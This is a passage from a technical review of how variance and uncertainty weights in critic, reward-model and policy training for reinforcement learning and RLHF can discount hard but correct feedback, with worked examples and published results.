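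Suppose a critic sees two states equally often. The calm state's outcomes average 0 with a variance of 1. The risky state loses 100 once in 100 visits and otherwise brings 0, so its mean is −1 and its variance is 99. If the critic can't tell the two states apart, it has to give them a single prediction. That prediction depends on the weights:

| Weighting | Calm weight | Risky weight | Prediction |
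|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | −0.50 |
| SUNRISE's limits, at their most extreme | 1 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| WIMLE's formula, 1/(σ + 1) | 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.15 |
| Inverse standard deviation, 1/σ | 1 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| Inverse variance, 1/σ² | 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Equal weights give the correct average loss over the two states, 0.5, while inverse-variance weights bring the estimated loss close to zero. If the policy could avoid both states by accepting a loss of 0.2, it should do so, but a policy that relied on the inverse-variance critic would enter them.

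Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty wouldn't help. The risky state's variance is purely aleatoric, and repeated visits would confirm that. The critic is supposed to learn the average of these noisy outcomes, and the rare loss determines that average.

The example requires a variance estimate that can distinguish the two states even though the main prediction can't. A separate variance network or a world model could provide one. If the variance came from the same features as the prediction, both states would get the same variance and therefore the same weight, and the prediction would stay at −0.5.

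Deep variance weighting might also avoid the problem, but for a different reason. It trains its variance network with a Huber loss, which limits the influence of very large errors. If the predicted value of the risky state is correct, at −1, the squared residual is 1 on 99 of 100 visits and 9,801 on the other. The average is 99, but the network's estimate would settle at about 1 under the Huber loss. Without rescaled rewards, the network would badly underestimate the variance, and the two states would get roughly equal weights.

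If the critic can distinguish the states, the first lemma applies and it can eventually predict −1 for the risky state under any positive weights. However, estimating a state's mean with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 400 visits for the risky state, compared with 4 for the calm one.

Estimating the variances from the same data causes another problem when samples are small. In 37% of sets of 100 visits to a risky state, the loss never occurs. The average and the estimated variance are then both 0, so the state looks perfectly safe and gets the highest weight. Sets that include the loss get a high variance and a low weight. A critic that generalises across many such states would learn mostly from those where the loss had not yet occurred.

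### Value models for language models

None of the value models in the 2025 and 2026 language-model work discussed here divides its own training loss by a learned variance. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), methods that don't train a value model, such as GRPO, have become the default. They save the memory that a second full-sized model would need.

When a system has a critic, the critic usually outputs one number and is trained with squared error. *Start Classifying* (2026) and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) both describe this as the standard set-up, with targets that can include the critic's own predictions (bootstrapping). *T1* (2026), which trains agents that work in a computer terminal, and *S3AC* (2026), which trains models to reason, both set λ to 1 to avoid bootstrapping in the critic's targets. In S3AC the policy's advantages still depend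 on the critic's predictions, so a bad prediction for one state can distort the policy's training even though it doesn't affect the targets of earlier states.

T1 also shows how poorly a new critic can fit. Its developers measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic that always predicts the same value. Without prior training, the critic started at −33.6, so the variance of its errors was about 35 times that of the returns. A variance learned from residuals at that point would have reflected almost entirely the critic's poor fit. With a warm-up phase before policy training, explained variance never fell below zero and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86.

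A critic can lose part of its training signal even if it doesn't learn a variance. S3AC's critic has a small output layer on top of a large language model, and early in training the output layer's gradients are much larger than the language model's. Developers commonly clip gradients, scaling them all down together when their combined size passes a limit. The output layer's gradients can push the total past that limit, and clipping then also shrinks the gradients that could teach the language model to represent a hard state differently from an easy one. S3AC's remedy includes starting the output layer with suitably small weights.

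Several newer critics handle noisy feedback differently. *VRPO* (2025) limits how much information passes through the value model, so that it keeps key words and filters out noise. *DFPO* (2026) and *DVPO* (2025) predict a distribution of values for each token. DVPO's training narrows the lower tail to reduce noisy deviations and widens the upper tail to encourage exploration. The risky state's loss of 100 would also fall in the lower tail, so narrowing that tail might suppress a real but rare penalty along with the noise.

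Other methods estimate uncertainty but use it for purposes other than weighting training targets. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses an ensemble-based estimate to choose among partial solutions during search. *CVPO* (2026) uses the variance of predicted values along an answer to adjust the policy's advantages.

*EasyPPO* (2026) comes closest to inverse-variance weighting. It samples several answers to each prompt and divides the critic's loss for that prompt by the standard deviation of their returns. Training the critic can't lower the loss by inflating the standard deviation, because it is calculated from the returns rather than learned. It also doesn't depend on the critic's residuals, so a poor fit alone doesn't reduce a prompt's weight.

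But only part of the spread of returns for a prompt is noise. EasyPPO's analysis splits the variance of the returns into two parts. One is the randomness that remains once part of the answer is known. The other is the difference in expected return between partial answers, which is what the critic should learn.

Suppose half the sampled answers to a medical question state the right dose and score 1, while the other half state the wrong dose and score 0. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.5. If 15 of 16 answers to another question score 1 and the last scores 0, the standard deviation is 0.24. The critic's loss on the dosage question therefore gets about half the weight of its loss on the other question. Yet once an answer states its dose, none of the spread is noise, because the dose determines the score. A critic that could check doses would predict every score correctly from that point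 on.

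## Weights and penalties in policy training

Uncertainty can also affect policy training, usually in one of two ways. A weight multiplies an output's training signal, so that an uncertain judgement changes the policy less. A penalty is subtracted from an uncertain output's reward, which discourages the policy from producing it. Both methods reinforce good outputs less when the judgement is uncertain, but a weight discourages bad outputs less, while a penalty discourages them more.

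### Where the two part ways

With weights, the basic policy update is

update = average of (weight × advantage × gradient of the output's log probability)

The developer treats the weight as a constant, but it still depends on which output the policy produced, so training effectively multiplies each output's advantage by its weight. In the table, uncertain outputs get either a weight of 0.1 or a penalty of 1, and outputs that are certain are unchanged.

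| Output | Advantage | With the weight | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, certain | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Good, uncertain | +2 | +0.2 | +1 |
| Bad, uncertain | −2 | −0.2 | −3 |
| Bad, certain | −2 | −2 | −2 |

(The penalty also lowers the average reward, which would shift the whole last column up by the same amount.)

The weight makes training push ten times harder against a bad output that looks certain than against an equally bad one that looks uncertain, so among bad outputs, training favours the uncertain ones. The penalty makes training favour the certain ones instead. Both effects are derived from the update rule, not from experiments.

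A bad output can even become more common. Suppose a quarter of the policy's answers to a medical question give the right dose and score 8. Another quarter give the wrong dose, half name the wrong drug, and both score 0. The average score is 2, so the advantages are +6, −2 and −2. If the reward model's uncertainty is high for doses and low for drugs, the first two groups might get a weight of 0.1 and the wrong-drug answers a weight of 1. The weighted advantages are then +0.6, −0.2 and −2, with an average of −0.9. The wrong-dose answers are above that average, so they gain probability as the policy moves away from the wrong drug.

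In this example the gain is temporary. Once the policy stops giving wrong-drug answers, the remaining answers all have the same weight, and the policy shifts toward the right dose at a tenth of the usual speed.

The effect can last if training also penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point, as RLHF usually does with a KL penalty. Training then settles where the weighted advantage balances the penalty. With a KL coefficient of 1, a weighted advantage of −2 multiplies an answer's starting probability by 0.14, before probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If uncertainty reduces the weighted advantage to −0.2, the multiplier is 0.82. Relative to their starting probabilities, bad answers with uncertain scores end up about six times as likely as those with confident scores.

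An uncertainty penalty can reverse the ranking of two answers, whereas a positive weight never changes the sign of an advantage. If a correct dose scores 2 and carries a penalty of 3, it ranks below a vague answer that scores 0 with certainty, and the policy learns to avoid stating doses.

### The search for a test

No published experiment appears to have tested whether answer-level weights lead policies towards bad outputs that look uncertain. Such a test would need to track how often the policy's outputs are both wrong and uncertain, with and without the weights.

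*Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) does use weights as low as 0.1, though. It trains a model on other language models' judgements and weights each answer by the product of the question's quality, a validator's confidence in the question and a judge's confidence in the answer, kept between 0.1 and 1. The first two factors are the same for every answer to a question, so only the judge's confidence can give one bad answer more weight than another. The minimum of 0.1 keeps uncertain answers in training to preserve exploration.

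*Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) deliberately uses a similar asymmetry. Its method penalises a wrong answer heavily if the policy assigned it a high probability, and hardly at all if the probability was low. This is meant to keep the policy exploring until it finds a right answer. The uncertainty is the policy's, so the method doesn't show what happens when a reward model is uncertain.

*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022) argues that emphasising low-reward episodes pushes the policy away from problematic situations and keeps its behaviour more varied, while emphasising high-reward episodes makes it settle sooner. If a reward model's uncertainty is mostly about bad outputs, uncertainty weights would shift the emphasis towards high-reward ones.

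Penalties have a clearer theoretical basis. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer. They derive a cautious replacement for the reward r:

effective reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the distribution is a bell curve, the formula gives the mean minus variance/(2β). At a β of 1, an answer with a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 counts as 0. One of the existing rules that the formula covers, "uncertainty-weighted optimization", is a penalty despite its name, because it subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. PURM's gain in policy training also came from a penalty.

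A developer can instead try to remove the uncertainty. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses a router to send uncertain comparisons to a stronger language model, then calculates the advantage from that model's judgments. Hard feedback then keeps its full influence, if the stronger model judges it correctly.

### Weights that ignore the answer

The derivation doesn't apply if all competing outputs share one weight. A weight on a whole prompt or state changes how much the policy learns there, but not which answer or action it learns to prefer. The risk then, as in reward models, is that hard cases get too little training.

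An early example, *Normality-Guided Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2022), gives a state a weight closer to 1 the more accurate the value model's predictions are there, so the policy learns mainly from states that the value model already predicts well. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) weights whole prompts in GRPO. It lowers the weight of prompts whose sampled answers differ in meaning and raises the weight of prompts whose rewards are more informative. The paper describes this as accepting bias in the update to reduce its variance. Hard prompts may well produce inconsistent answers, so the method could discount some prompts that are worth learning from.

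FlowCritic, which Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *FlowCritic*, developed for simulated robots, weights states by how variable their returns are. Its critic learns a whole distribution of returns with flow matching, a technique that trains a network to turn random noise into samples from the target distribution. For each state, FlowCritic draws ten possible returns and computes their coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. The weight is

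weight = e^(−0.1 × coefficient of variation)

and FlowCritic then rescales the weights to average 1. The critic's own loss doesn't use these weights, so it can't lower that loss by inflating the spread.

With this setting, most discounts are mild. If a state's returns have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the coefficient is 0.5 and the weight is 0.95. But if the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is still 5, the coefficient is 50 and the weight is below 0.01. A state can therefore lose nearly all its influence because its good and bad outcomes cancel out, even though the choice of action there may matter a great deal.

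The coefficient also mixes uncertainty from noisy rewards with uncertainty from missing training data. In a small artificial environment, Zhong and colleagues found that it was high where they had made the rewards noisy and outside the region that the training data covered. They take both results as support for the weights. Discounting unfamiliar states may stabilise training, but the policy also has the most to learn in those states.

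FlowCritic had the highest average return on all 12 robot-control tasks, over five random seeds. On Ant, a four-legged walking task, it scored 9,345, compared with 5,340 for standard PPO and 8,749 for the best alternative. These scores reflect the combined effect of the weights, the new critic and other changes. When Zhong and colleagues removed one component at a time on Ant, removing the weights reduced performance the most.

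Another of their results is hard to reconcile with that. Replacing the 0.1 in the formula with 0.01 gave similar learning curves, even though it makes most weights almost equal. For example, a state with a coefficient of 1 then has a weight of 0.99. The benefit may come from a few states with very large coefficients, but Zhong and colleagues don't report how the weights were distributed.

They also prove that some positive setting reduces the variance of the policy update, in a simplified calculation that leaves out correlations within each run. The proof covers only variance, so the update could still neglect hard states.

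### UARM and the bad answer that looks uncertain

UARM, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, gives each answer its own weight, so the derivation does apply. Its reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward, which are levels the reward should fall below with given probabilities. A step called conformal calibration then uses held-out ratings to determine how wide an interval must be to contain the true rating 90% of the time.

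The training loss for the quantiles doesn't divide errors by the width of the interval, so a wide interval doesn't weaken the reward model's own feedback. But the width can reflect poor fit, as a learned variance can. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because a model that can't distinguish right doses from wrong ones needs a wide interval to cover the ratings of both.

In policy training, UARM converts the width into a noise variance for each answer. It then subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the scores in the group and treats the remainder as signal:

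weight = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this answer)

The new advantage is this weight times the gap between the answer's score and the group average, divided by the square root of the signal variance. UARM seems to overestimate the noise when it converts the interval's width to a standard deviation. For a bell curve, a 90% interval is about 3.3 standard deviations wide, but UARM divides the width by about 1.6, which makes the noise variance four times too large.

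The paper illustrates the method with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good, short answer scores 8. A padded answer full of buzzwords scores 20 because it confuses the reward model. The four scores average 9, so standard GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. According to the paper, UARM reduces the padded answer's advantage to nearly zero.

UARM doesn't correct the good answer's negative advantage, because it still uses the unweighted average. Suppose the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the others have 1. The padded answer's advantage falls to about +0.40, but the good answer's also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.22, because the method now divides by a smaller number.

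The same arithmetic also reduces the penalty for bad answers. If the confusing answer had scored 11 points below the average instead of above it, with the same variances, its advantage would have changed from −1.66 to −0.40.

The published experiments don't show whether this matters, because they test only the reward model. They rank test answers by uncertainty and measure how well each method predicts the ratings of the most certain half. This excludes the uncertain half, which are the answers UARM would discount. On HelpSteer, UARM explained 54.3% of the variation in ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best alternatives. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it explained 98.5%, compared with 95.5%. The paper has no policy-training results and leaves broader tests of that kind to future work, although its abstract mentions less reward hacking and better alignment.

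### Variance in the KL term

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward alone and scale the KL penalty instead. Their version of PPO maximises

reward − variance × log(new probability / starting probability)

so the policy pays more for changing the probability of an answer whose reward is uncertain. They derive an optimal policy in which an answer's probability grows with its reward divided by its variance, and compare this with the Sharpe ratio, a measure of an investment's return relative to its risk.

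Their formula is exact only if all answers to a prompt have the same variance. Otherwise, because the probabilities must sum to one, the solution subtracts a threshold from every reward and divides the result by the variance. For answers below the threshold, a larger variance means a smaller cut in probability. Two answers that are 2 below the threshold, with variances of 1 and 10, end up with the same sixfold difference as in the weighted example. Scaling the KL term therefore affects bad outputs the way a weight does rather than a penalty.

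Banerjee and colleagues estimated the variance outside the policy's training. For GPT-2, they trained ten reward models on the same data and measured the variance of their scores. For Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, they asked a large language model to score each text with an interval, made wider if people were likely to disagree. For each pairing of a policy and a reward source, they trained 80 policies with standard PPO and 80 with the new version.

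| Policy and reward source | Variance of results, standard | Variance of results, new | Worse than the start, standard | Worse than the start, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten reward models | 0.076 | 0.012 | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.18 | 0.02 | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 | 0.04 | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 29% | 24% |

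Results varied less with the method in all seven pairings, but average rewards were statistically indistinguishable.

Part of the improvement may come from a stronger KL penalty. In the published algorithm, standard PPO multiplies the KL term by 1, and the new version multiplies it by the variance. On the 1-to-100 scale that the language models used, an interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33. A policy that stays much closer to its starting point will vary less from run to run, regardless of which answers are uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues found that the advantage shrank when they narrowed the scale, but this would happen whether the advantage came from the stronger penalty or from the uncertainty weighting. A comparison with a constant KL penalty of the same average strength would help to distinguish the two explanations.

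### A learned scale in DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It gives each answer an implicit reward, which is the change in the answer's log probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant. DPO then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the margin, which is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. If training has raised the preferred answer's log probability by 12 and lowered the rejected answer's by 8, the difference is 20. With a constant of 0.05, the margin is 1, which gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.73.

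Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add two things to DPO. One is a required lead, which depends on how strongly the annotators preferred the better answer, on a scale from 1 to 3. The other is a learned scale q for each prompt. In the main version of their method, UNM-DPO, the loss is

loss = log(1 + e^(−d/q)), where d = margin − required lead

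The residual d is negative whenever the policy falls short of the required lead, even if it ranks the pair correctly. Raising q then lowers the loss, as it does for a misranked pair in a reward model. For example, if the annotators' preference has strength 3 and the margin is 1, d is −2. Raising q from 1 to 2 then cuts the loss from 2.13 to 1.31 and the size of its gradient with respect to the margin from 0.88 to 0.37. When d is positive, lowering q reduces the loss.

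For a given margin, a stronger preference makes the residual more negative. A prompt may therefore receive a high scale when the annotators saw a clear difference that the policy has not yet learned, as happens with hard but correct feedback.

An earlier version learned the scale and the policy together. Most residuals were negative, and the scales rose almost to their upper limit of 2, averaging 1.99. The loss fell, but the policy won only 52.6% of comparisons with a matched policy whose scale was fixed at 1, a lead within the margin of error. This is direct evidence that a language model's training can lower its loss by raising a learned scale. But nearly every prompt got the same scale, so the change weakened all the feedback about equally and did not single out the hard prompts.

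In their final method, Khorasani and colleagues divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies, called pilots, each on four of the groups. Each pilot supplies the residuals for the group it did not train on, so memorised labels can't make the residuals artificially small. A small network then learns the scale from features of the prompt alone. Its output must stay between 0.5 and 2, and its geometric mean over the training prompts must be 1, so the scales can't all rise together. As a further safeguard, they freeze the network before training the policy that people will use.

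The limits matter most in the worst case. For any given negative residual, they keep the pull at the lowest scale to less than six times the pull at the highest, a far narrower range than in the sine-wave experiments. Freezing the scale stops the final policy's errors from affecting it, which breaks the loop between poor fit and low weight. But it also prevents a prompt's scale from coming down once the policy has learned the prompt.

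The pilots don't distinguish noise from difficulty. If a dosage question is hard for all five pilots, its residual is negative on held-out data too. In one 8-billion-parameter run, the scales came from 1-billion-parameter pilots, so difficulty for a small model determined the weights used to train a larger one.

### What the scale added

The strongest version of UNM-DPO also divides each answer's change in log probability by its length. Khorasani and colleagues show that without this step, a prompt whose answers vary more in length can get a higher scale even if nothing else differs. They compared this version with a control that lacked only the learned scale, and trained both from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

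| Test | Learned scale | Scale fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins over DPO, 400 prompts | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Wins over DPO, 800 prompts | 65.3% | 56.6% |
| AlpacaEval, wins over GPT-4-Turbo | 21.6% | 17.8% |

A reward model judged the first two tests, and GPT-4.1 judged AlpacaEval, whose win rates are corrected for length. In a head-to-head comparison on the 800 prompts, the policy with the learned scale won 57.7% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%). This is good evidence that a bounded, frozen scale can help on average. However, both policies come from a single random seed and the interval covers only the choice of test prompts, so another training run might give a larger or smaller gap.

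It is less clear which safeguards are necessary. Removing the geometric-mean rule and the penalty on extreme scales made no consistent difference; the results were 69.0% on the 400 prompts and 64.6% on the 800. All these versions kept the limits of 0.5 and 2 and used frozen scales from held-out pilots.

The gains also do not show that the scale detected noisy labels. Khorasani and colleagues warn that variation in the learned scale "does not establish underlying annotation-noise heterogeneity", and give an example in which two prompts with identical residuals can have different scales. Apart from a separate check on annotator agreement, they did not examine whether the labels on high-scale prompts were noisy or merely hard.

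Another of their experiments gives a reason to doubt the noise explanation. They trained a network to predict from the prompt how much annotators would disagree, and built the scale from its predictions. On held-out prompts, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was only 0.015, so the network had learned almost nothing about disagreement. Yet the resulting 1-billion-parameter policy beat DPO on 54.4% of the 800 prompts, compared with 50.6% for the version with required leads and no learned scale. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but if it is real, it didn't come from identifying noisy prompts.

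## Training losses that limit down-weighting

UNM-DPO limits its learned scale outside the loss, by restricting it to a fixed range and freezing it before the final run. Other methods change the loss so that a high variance reduces an example's weight less, or not at all. The learned variance doesn't distinguish hard feedback from noise, so a loss that preserves the influence of hard feedback also preserves the influence of noise.

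Most of the evidence comes from regression, where a network predicts a number. It applies most directly to reward models trained on ratings and to value models trained on returns.

### Equal weights

The simplest remedy is to train the prediction with squared error. A hard example with a residual of 2 then produces a gradient 20 times as large as an easy one with a residual of 0.1. Learning a single variance shared by all examples preserves this ratio. The variance settles at the average squared residual and divides every gradient by the same number, which changes the size of the training steps but not the relative weights of the examples.

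Equal weighting wastes data when label noise is real and uneven. If half the labels have a noise variance of 0.01, the other half have a variance of 1, and all measure the same quantity, equal weighting needs about 25 times as many labels as inverse-variance weighting to reach the same precision.

That disadvantage is hard to find in standard benchmarks. Seitzer and colleagues found that squared error gave the lowest prediction error, or statistically tied for it, on each of 12 UCI regression datasets. They suspect that poor fits are the main reason practitioners so often settle for a constant variance.

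### Beta-weighted likelihood

Seitzer and colleagues propose a compromise, which multiplies the Gaussian likelihood loss by a power of the variance:

loss = stop(v^β) × (½ log v + r²/2v)

Here "stop" marks the stop-gradient, so training treats that factor as a constant. Without it, the loss at a beta of 1 would be ½ v log v + ½ r². That loss is lowest at a variance v of about 0.37 for any residual r, so the learned variance would not depend on the size of the errors.

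With the stop-gradient, the variance still settles at r², but the gradient for the prediction is now r/v^(1−β). Once v matches r², the pull is |r|^(2β−1):

| Beta | Pull at a residual of 0.1 | Pull at a residual of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain likelihood) | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 |

With a beta of 1, each example pulls on the prediction as it would under squared error. With a beta of 0.5, each example's weight is one over the standard deviation instead of one over the variance. In the sine test, where a fitted point could weigh 800 times as much as an unfitted one, that would reduce the ratio to about 28. When the noise is real, as in the example with noise variances of 0.01 and 1, a beta of 0.5 needs only about 1.7 times as many labels as the best weighting.

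Seitzer and colleagues tested five values of beta. The table shows the root mean squared error on their two object-moving tasks. The last two columns give the number of UCI datasets on which each loss was best or statistically tied for best.

| Loss | ObjectSlide error | Robot-arm error | UCI, error | UCI, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta 0 | 0.0192 | 0.00163 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Beta 0.25 | 0.0107 | 0.00102 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
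| Beta 0.5 | 0.0064 | 0.00096 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Beta 0.75 | 0.0087 | 0.00098 | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Beta 1 | 0.0074 | 0.00102 | 9 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Squared error | 0.0068 | 0.00103 | 12 of 12 | n/a |

Even a beta of 0.25 removed most of the extra error on the robot arm. On ObjectSlide, a beta of 0.5 and squared error differed by less than the variation between runs. On the robot arm, a beta of 0.5 was about 7% better than squared error, much more than the variation between runs, so a mild discount can help the main prediction. In the UCI columns, predictions improved as beta rose, but the likelihood, which also depends on the variances, was best in the middle of the range.

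The results on molecules are similar. The plain likelihood loss did 4% to 7% worse than squared error on four related energies. Jordahn and colleagues found that with beta tuned on held-out data, the loss did slightly better than squared error on three of them and 3% worse on the fourth.

Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with a beta of 0.5, but say that the right value depends on the task. If high-variance points are outliers from noisy regions, a developer may be willing to devote less of the network's capacity to them. If those points are difficult and important, the developer should choose a higher beta. Seitzer and colleagues also warn against using the weighted loss to monitor training, because its value no longer reflects model quality.

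*Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) reports a test closer to hard-but-correct feedback. The training data combined 498 noisy points from the middle of a curve with two isolated points, one on each side, whose labels lay exactly on the true curve. With the plain likelihood loss, the network soon fitted most of the data, then raised the variance at one isolated point and never fitted it. A beta of 0.5 did not fully solve the problem, but a beta of 1 did. A rare, correct label may therefore need more protection than the usual setting gives.

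*CAAL* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case. It predicts how evenly chemicals are mixed across airborne particles from routine weather and pollution measurements. These leave out most of the detail about individual particles, so similar inputs can have very different targets. The paper compares training losses under ten rules for choosing which simulations to label. A beta of 1 gave a higher error than the plain likelihood loss under eight of the ten rules. With randomly chosen simulations, the error was 0.0702 with a beta of 1 and 0.0684 with the plain likelihood loss. A beta of 0.5 gave mixed results. The differences are small, and each figure is the best from a series of labelling rounds, but the results fit the theory that discounting helps when the spread really is noise.

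Even a mild discount can be too strong for value models. In the example of the rare loss of 100, setting beta to 0.5 would move the shared prediction from −0.50 to −0.09.

### Training the prediction separately

A developer can also keep the variance output and stop it from influencing the prediction at all. Stirn and colleagues do this with two changes to ordinary likelihood training. They multiply the gradient for the prediction by the variance, which cancels the division, and they stop the variance output's gradient before it reaches the features that both outputs share. The result is equivalent to training on

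loss = ½ r² + ½ log v + stop(r²)/2v

with the shared features also held constant in the variance terms. Stirn and colleagues call a model "faithful" if adding a variance output doesn't make its main predictions worse. They prove that their method achieves this, because from the same random starting point every update to the prediction is identical to the update under squared error.

On 11 UCI datasets, with targets rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the plain likelihood loss sometimes produced much larger errors than squared error did. On a dataset about naval vessels, its error was 0.533, compared with 0.0247 for both squared error and the faithful method. On one about yachts, its error was 0.657, compared with 0.0226 for both. The plain loss matched the best error on one dataset, while a beta of 0.5 did so on seven, a beta of 1 on six, and the faithful method on all 11.

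Neither change was enough alone. On the naval data, the error was 0.207 with the division by the variance cancelled but the variance output still training the shared features, and 0.581 with the division kept and that training blocked. So a variance output can damage the main prediction even when every example has equal weight, because it pulls the shared features towards predicting the errors.

A beta of 1 also lets the variance output's gradient change the shared features, yet its error on the naval data was only 0.0262. This is probably because beta weighting multiplies that gradient, as well as the mean's, by the variance v. Without this scaling, the variance output's gradient can become very large and dominate the shared features when variances are tiny, as they are in a well-fitted dataset.

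The guarantee also means that the faithful method can never predict better than squared error. Stirn and colleagues found that this mattered in data on how well different guide sequences for the CRISPR-Cas13 system suppress a gene. On one set of repeated measurements, partial discounting with a beta of 0.5 reduced the error from 0.294 to 0.286. The plain likelihood loss, which discounts fully, was slightly worse than squared error on all six versions of the data. The gain from partial discounting was about as large after they averaged the repeated measurements, which removes some of the noise, so noise may not fully explain it.

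Repeated measurements also allow a better estimate of the noise. Stirn and colleagues train one model on individual measurements and another on less noisy data, then subtract the second learned variance from the first. If both models misfit the data in the same way, the misfit cancels and only noise remains. In a test on images of handwritten digits, this recovered the pattern of noise they had added. A reward-model developer with four independent ratings per answer could compare a model trained on single ratings with one trained on averages. Averaging four ratings leaves a quarter of the noise variance, so the difference between the two learned variances would be three quarters of it. Weights based on that estimate would discount disputed ratings without discounting unanimous ones that the model can't yet predict.

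Split training leaves the down-weighting in place. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg, 2019) alternates between updating the prediction with the variance fixed and updating the variance with the prediction fixed, because an unknown average and the spread around it can't both be estimated from a single label. But the prediction updates still use the likelihood loss, so the pull on the prediction is still r/v, the error divided by the variance, and a hard example loses as much weight as before. The method can improve the variance estimates, but the model can still lower its loss by raising the variance on hard examples.

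Jordahn and colleagues train the network with squared error, freeze it, and only then fit small variance layers on held-out data. Fitting these layers therefore leaves the squared-error model's main predictions unchanged. Memorised labels can't make the variances collapse, because the network never trained on the held-out examples.

This order can remove information that the variance output needs, and the faithful method has the same problem. Suppose the correct score depends only on the dose and the amount of disagreement depends only on the tone. A network trained only to predict scores may discard information about tone, leaving a variance output that reads its last layer unable to identify divisive answers. Jordahn and colleagues therefore fit a separate variance layer to each of the network's internal layers and combine the results. In predicting the free energy of molecules, their method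 had an average likelihood loss of −3.16 on test data, compared with −1.48 for the faithful method and −2.84 for ordinary joint training (lower is better).

The method needs little extra data. On one of the energy targets, it beat the jointly trained networks with 200 held-out molecules, about 0.2% of the size of the training set. It also worked on two chemistry models that other researchers had already trained on 100 million molecules, where retraining with a variance output would have been impractical. Retraining large reward models poses a similar problem, although the method may need more held-out examples for text ratings than for molecules.

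As a compromise, Jiang and colleagues train the prediction with squared error, which keeps hard examples at full weight, but let the variance loss influence the shared features at a tenth of its normal strength. This gave a lower error than the plain likelihood loss under eight of their ten labelling rules, and a lower error than the faithful method under six.

Under any of these separated losses, noisy labels also keep their full influence, so they do as much harm as they would under squared error. The losses prevent down-weighting only during the model's own training. If a developer later uses the variance to weight policy updates, hard cases can lose influence over the policy.

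### Giving uncertain examples more weight

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, reverse the weighting. Their method, DUO, is for datasets in which some target values are rare, such as photographs of very old people in a set used for estimating age. The loss for the prediction is

loss = (1 + w × stop(σ)) × ½ r²

where σ is the learned standard deviation and w is larger the rarer the label is in the training data. A separate loss trains σ to match the size of the residual. When it does, the pull is |r| + w·r². With w at 1, that is 0.11 for the easy example and 6 for the hard one, so the hard example now pulls about 55 times as strongly.

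The table gives the average error on the rarest targets, those in ranges with fewer than 20 training examples. IMDB-WIKI and AgeDB are sets of face photographs, and their errors are in years. AAV2 is a set of virus protein variants scored for viability.

| Training | IMDB-WIKI | AgeDB | AAV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 25.5 | 13.4 | 7.37 |
| Gaussian likelihood | 25.8 | 14.3 | 7.88 |
| DUO without the weight | 24.6 | 12.2 | 4.11 |
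| DUO | 22.9 | 9.9 | 4.11 |

The likelihood loss was slightly worse than squared error on all three datasets, as we would expect from discounting. The reversed weight helped on both photograph datasets but made almost no difference on the protein dataset, where the gain came from the rest of the method, which includes a loss that arranges the network's features by how much the predicted distributions overlap.

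The size of the gain on AgeDB is uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives DUO's error on the rarest ages as 11.8 instead of 9.9. Removing the weight also removes the adjustment for rarity, so the comparison doesn't show how much the uncertainty contributes by itself. DUO can also increase the error on common targets. On IMDB-WIKI, the error over the whole test set was 7.83 years with squared error and 8.42 with DUO.

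Zhou and colleagues did not test DUO on data with deliberately wrong labels, where reversed weighting looks most dangerous. The learned σ depends on the input, so by itself it would strengthen a wrongly labelled example and its correctly labelled neighbours equally. But the rarity factor depends on the label, so it could give the wrongly labelled example more weight than its neighbours if the wrong label is rare.

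Suppose experts rate 90% of medical answers +1 and 10% −1, and w is one over the label's share of the data. Among answers that deserve +1, one label in ten is wrong. A model trained with squared error would predict the average label, 0.8. With DUO's weights, the loss is lowest at a prediction of about 0.31, because each wrong label counts nearly five times as much as a correct one. If the rare labels were all correct warnings about doses, the same weights would help the model learn them.

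### Charging for variance, or capping it

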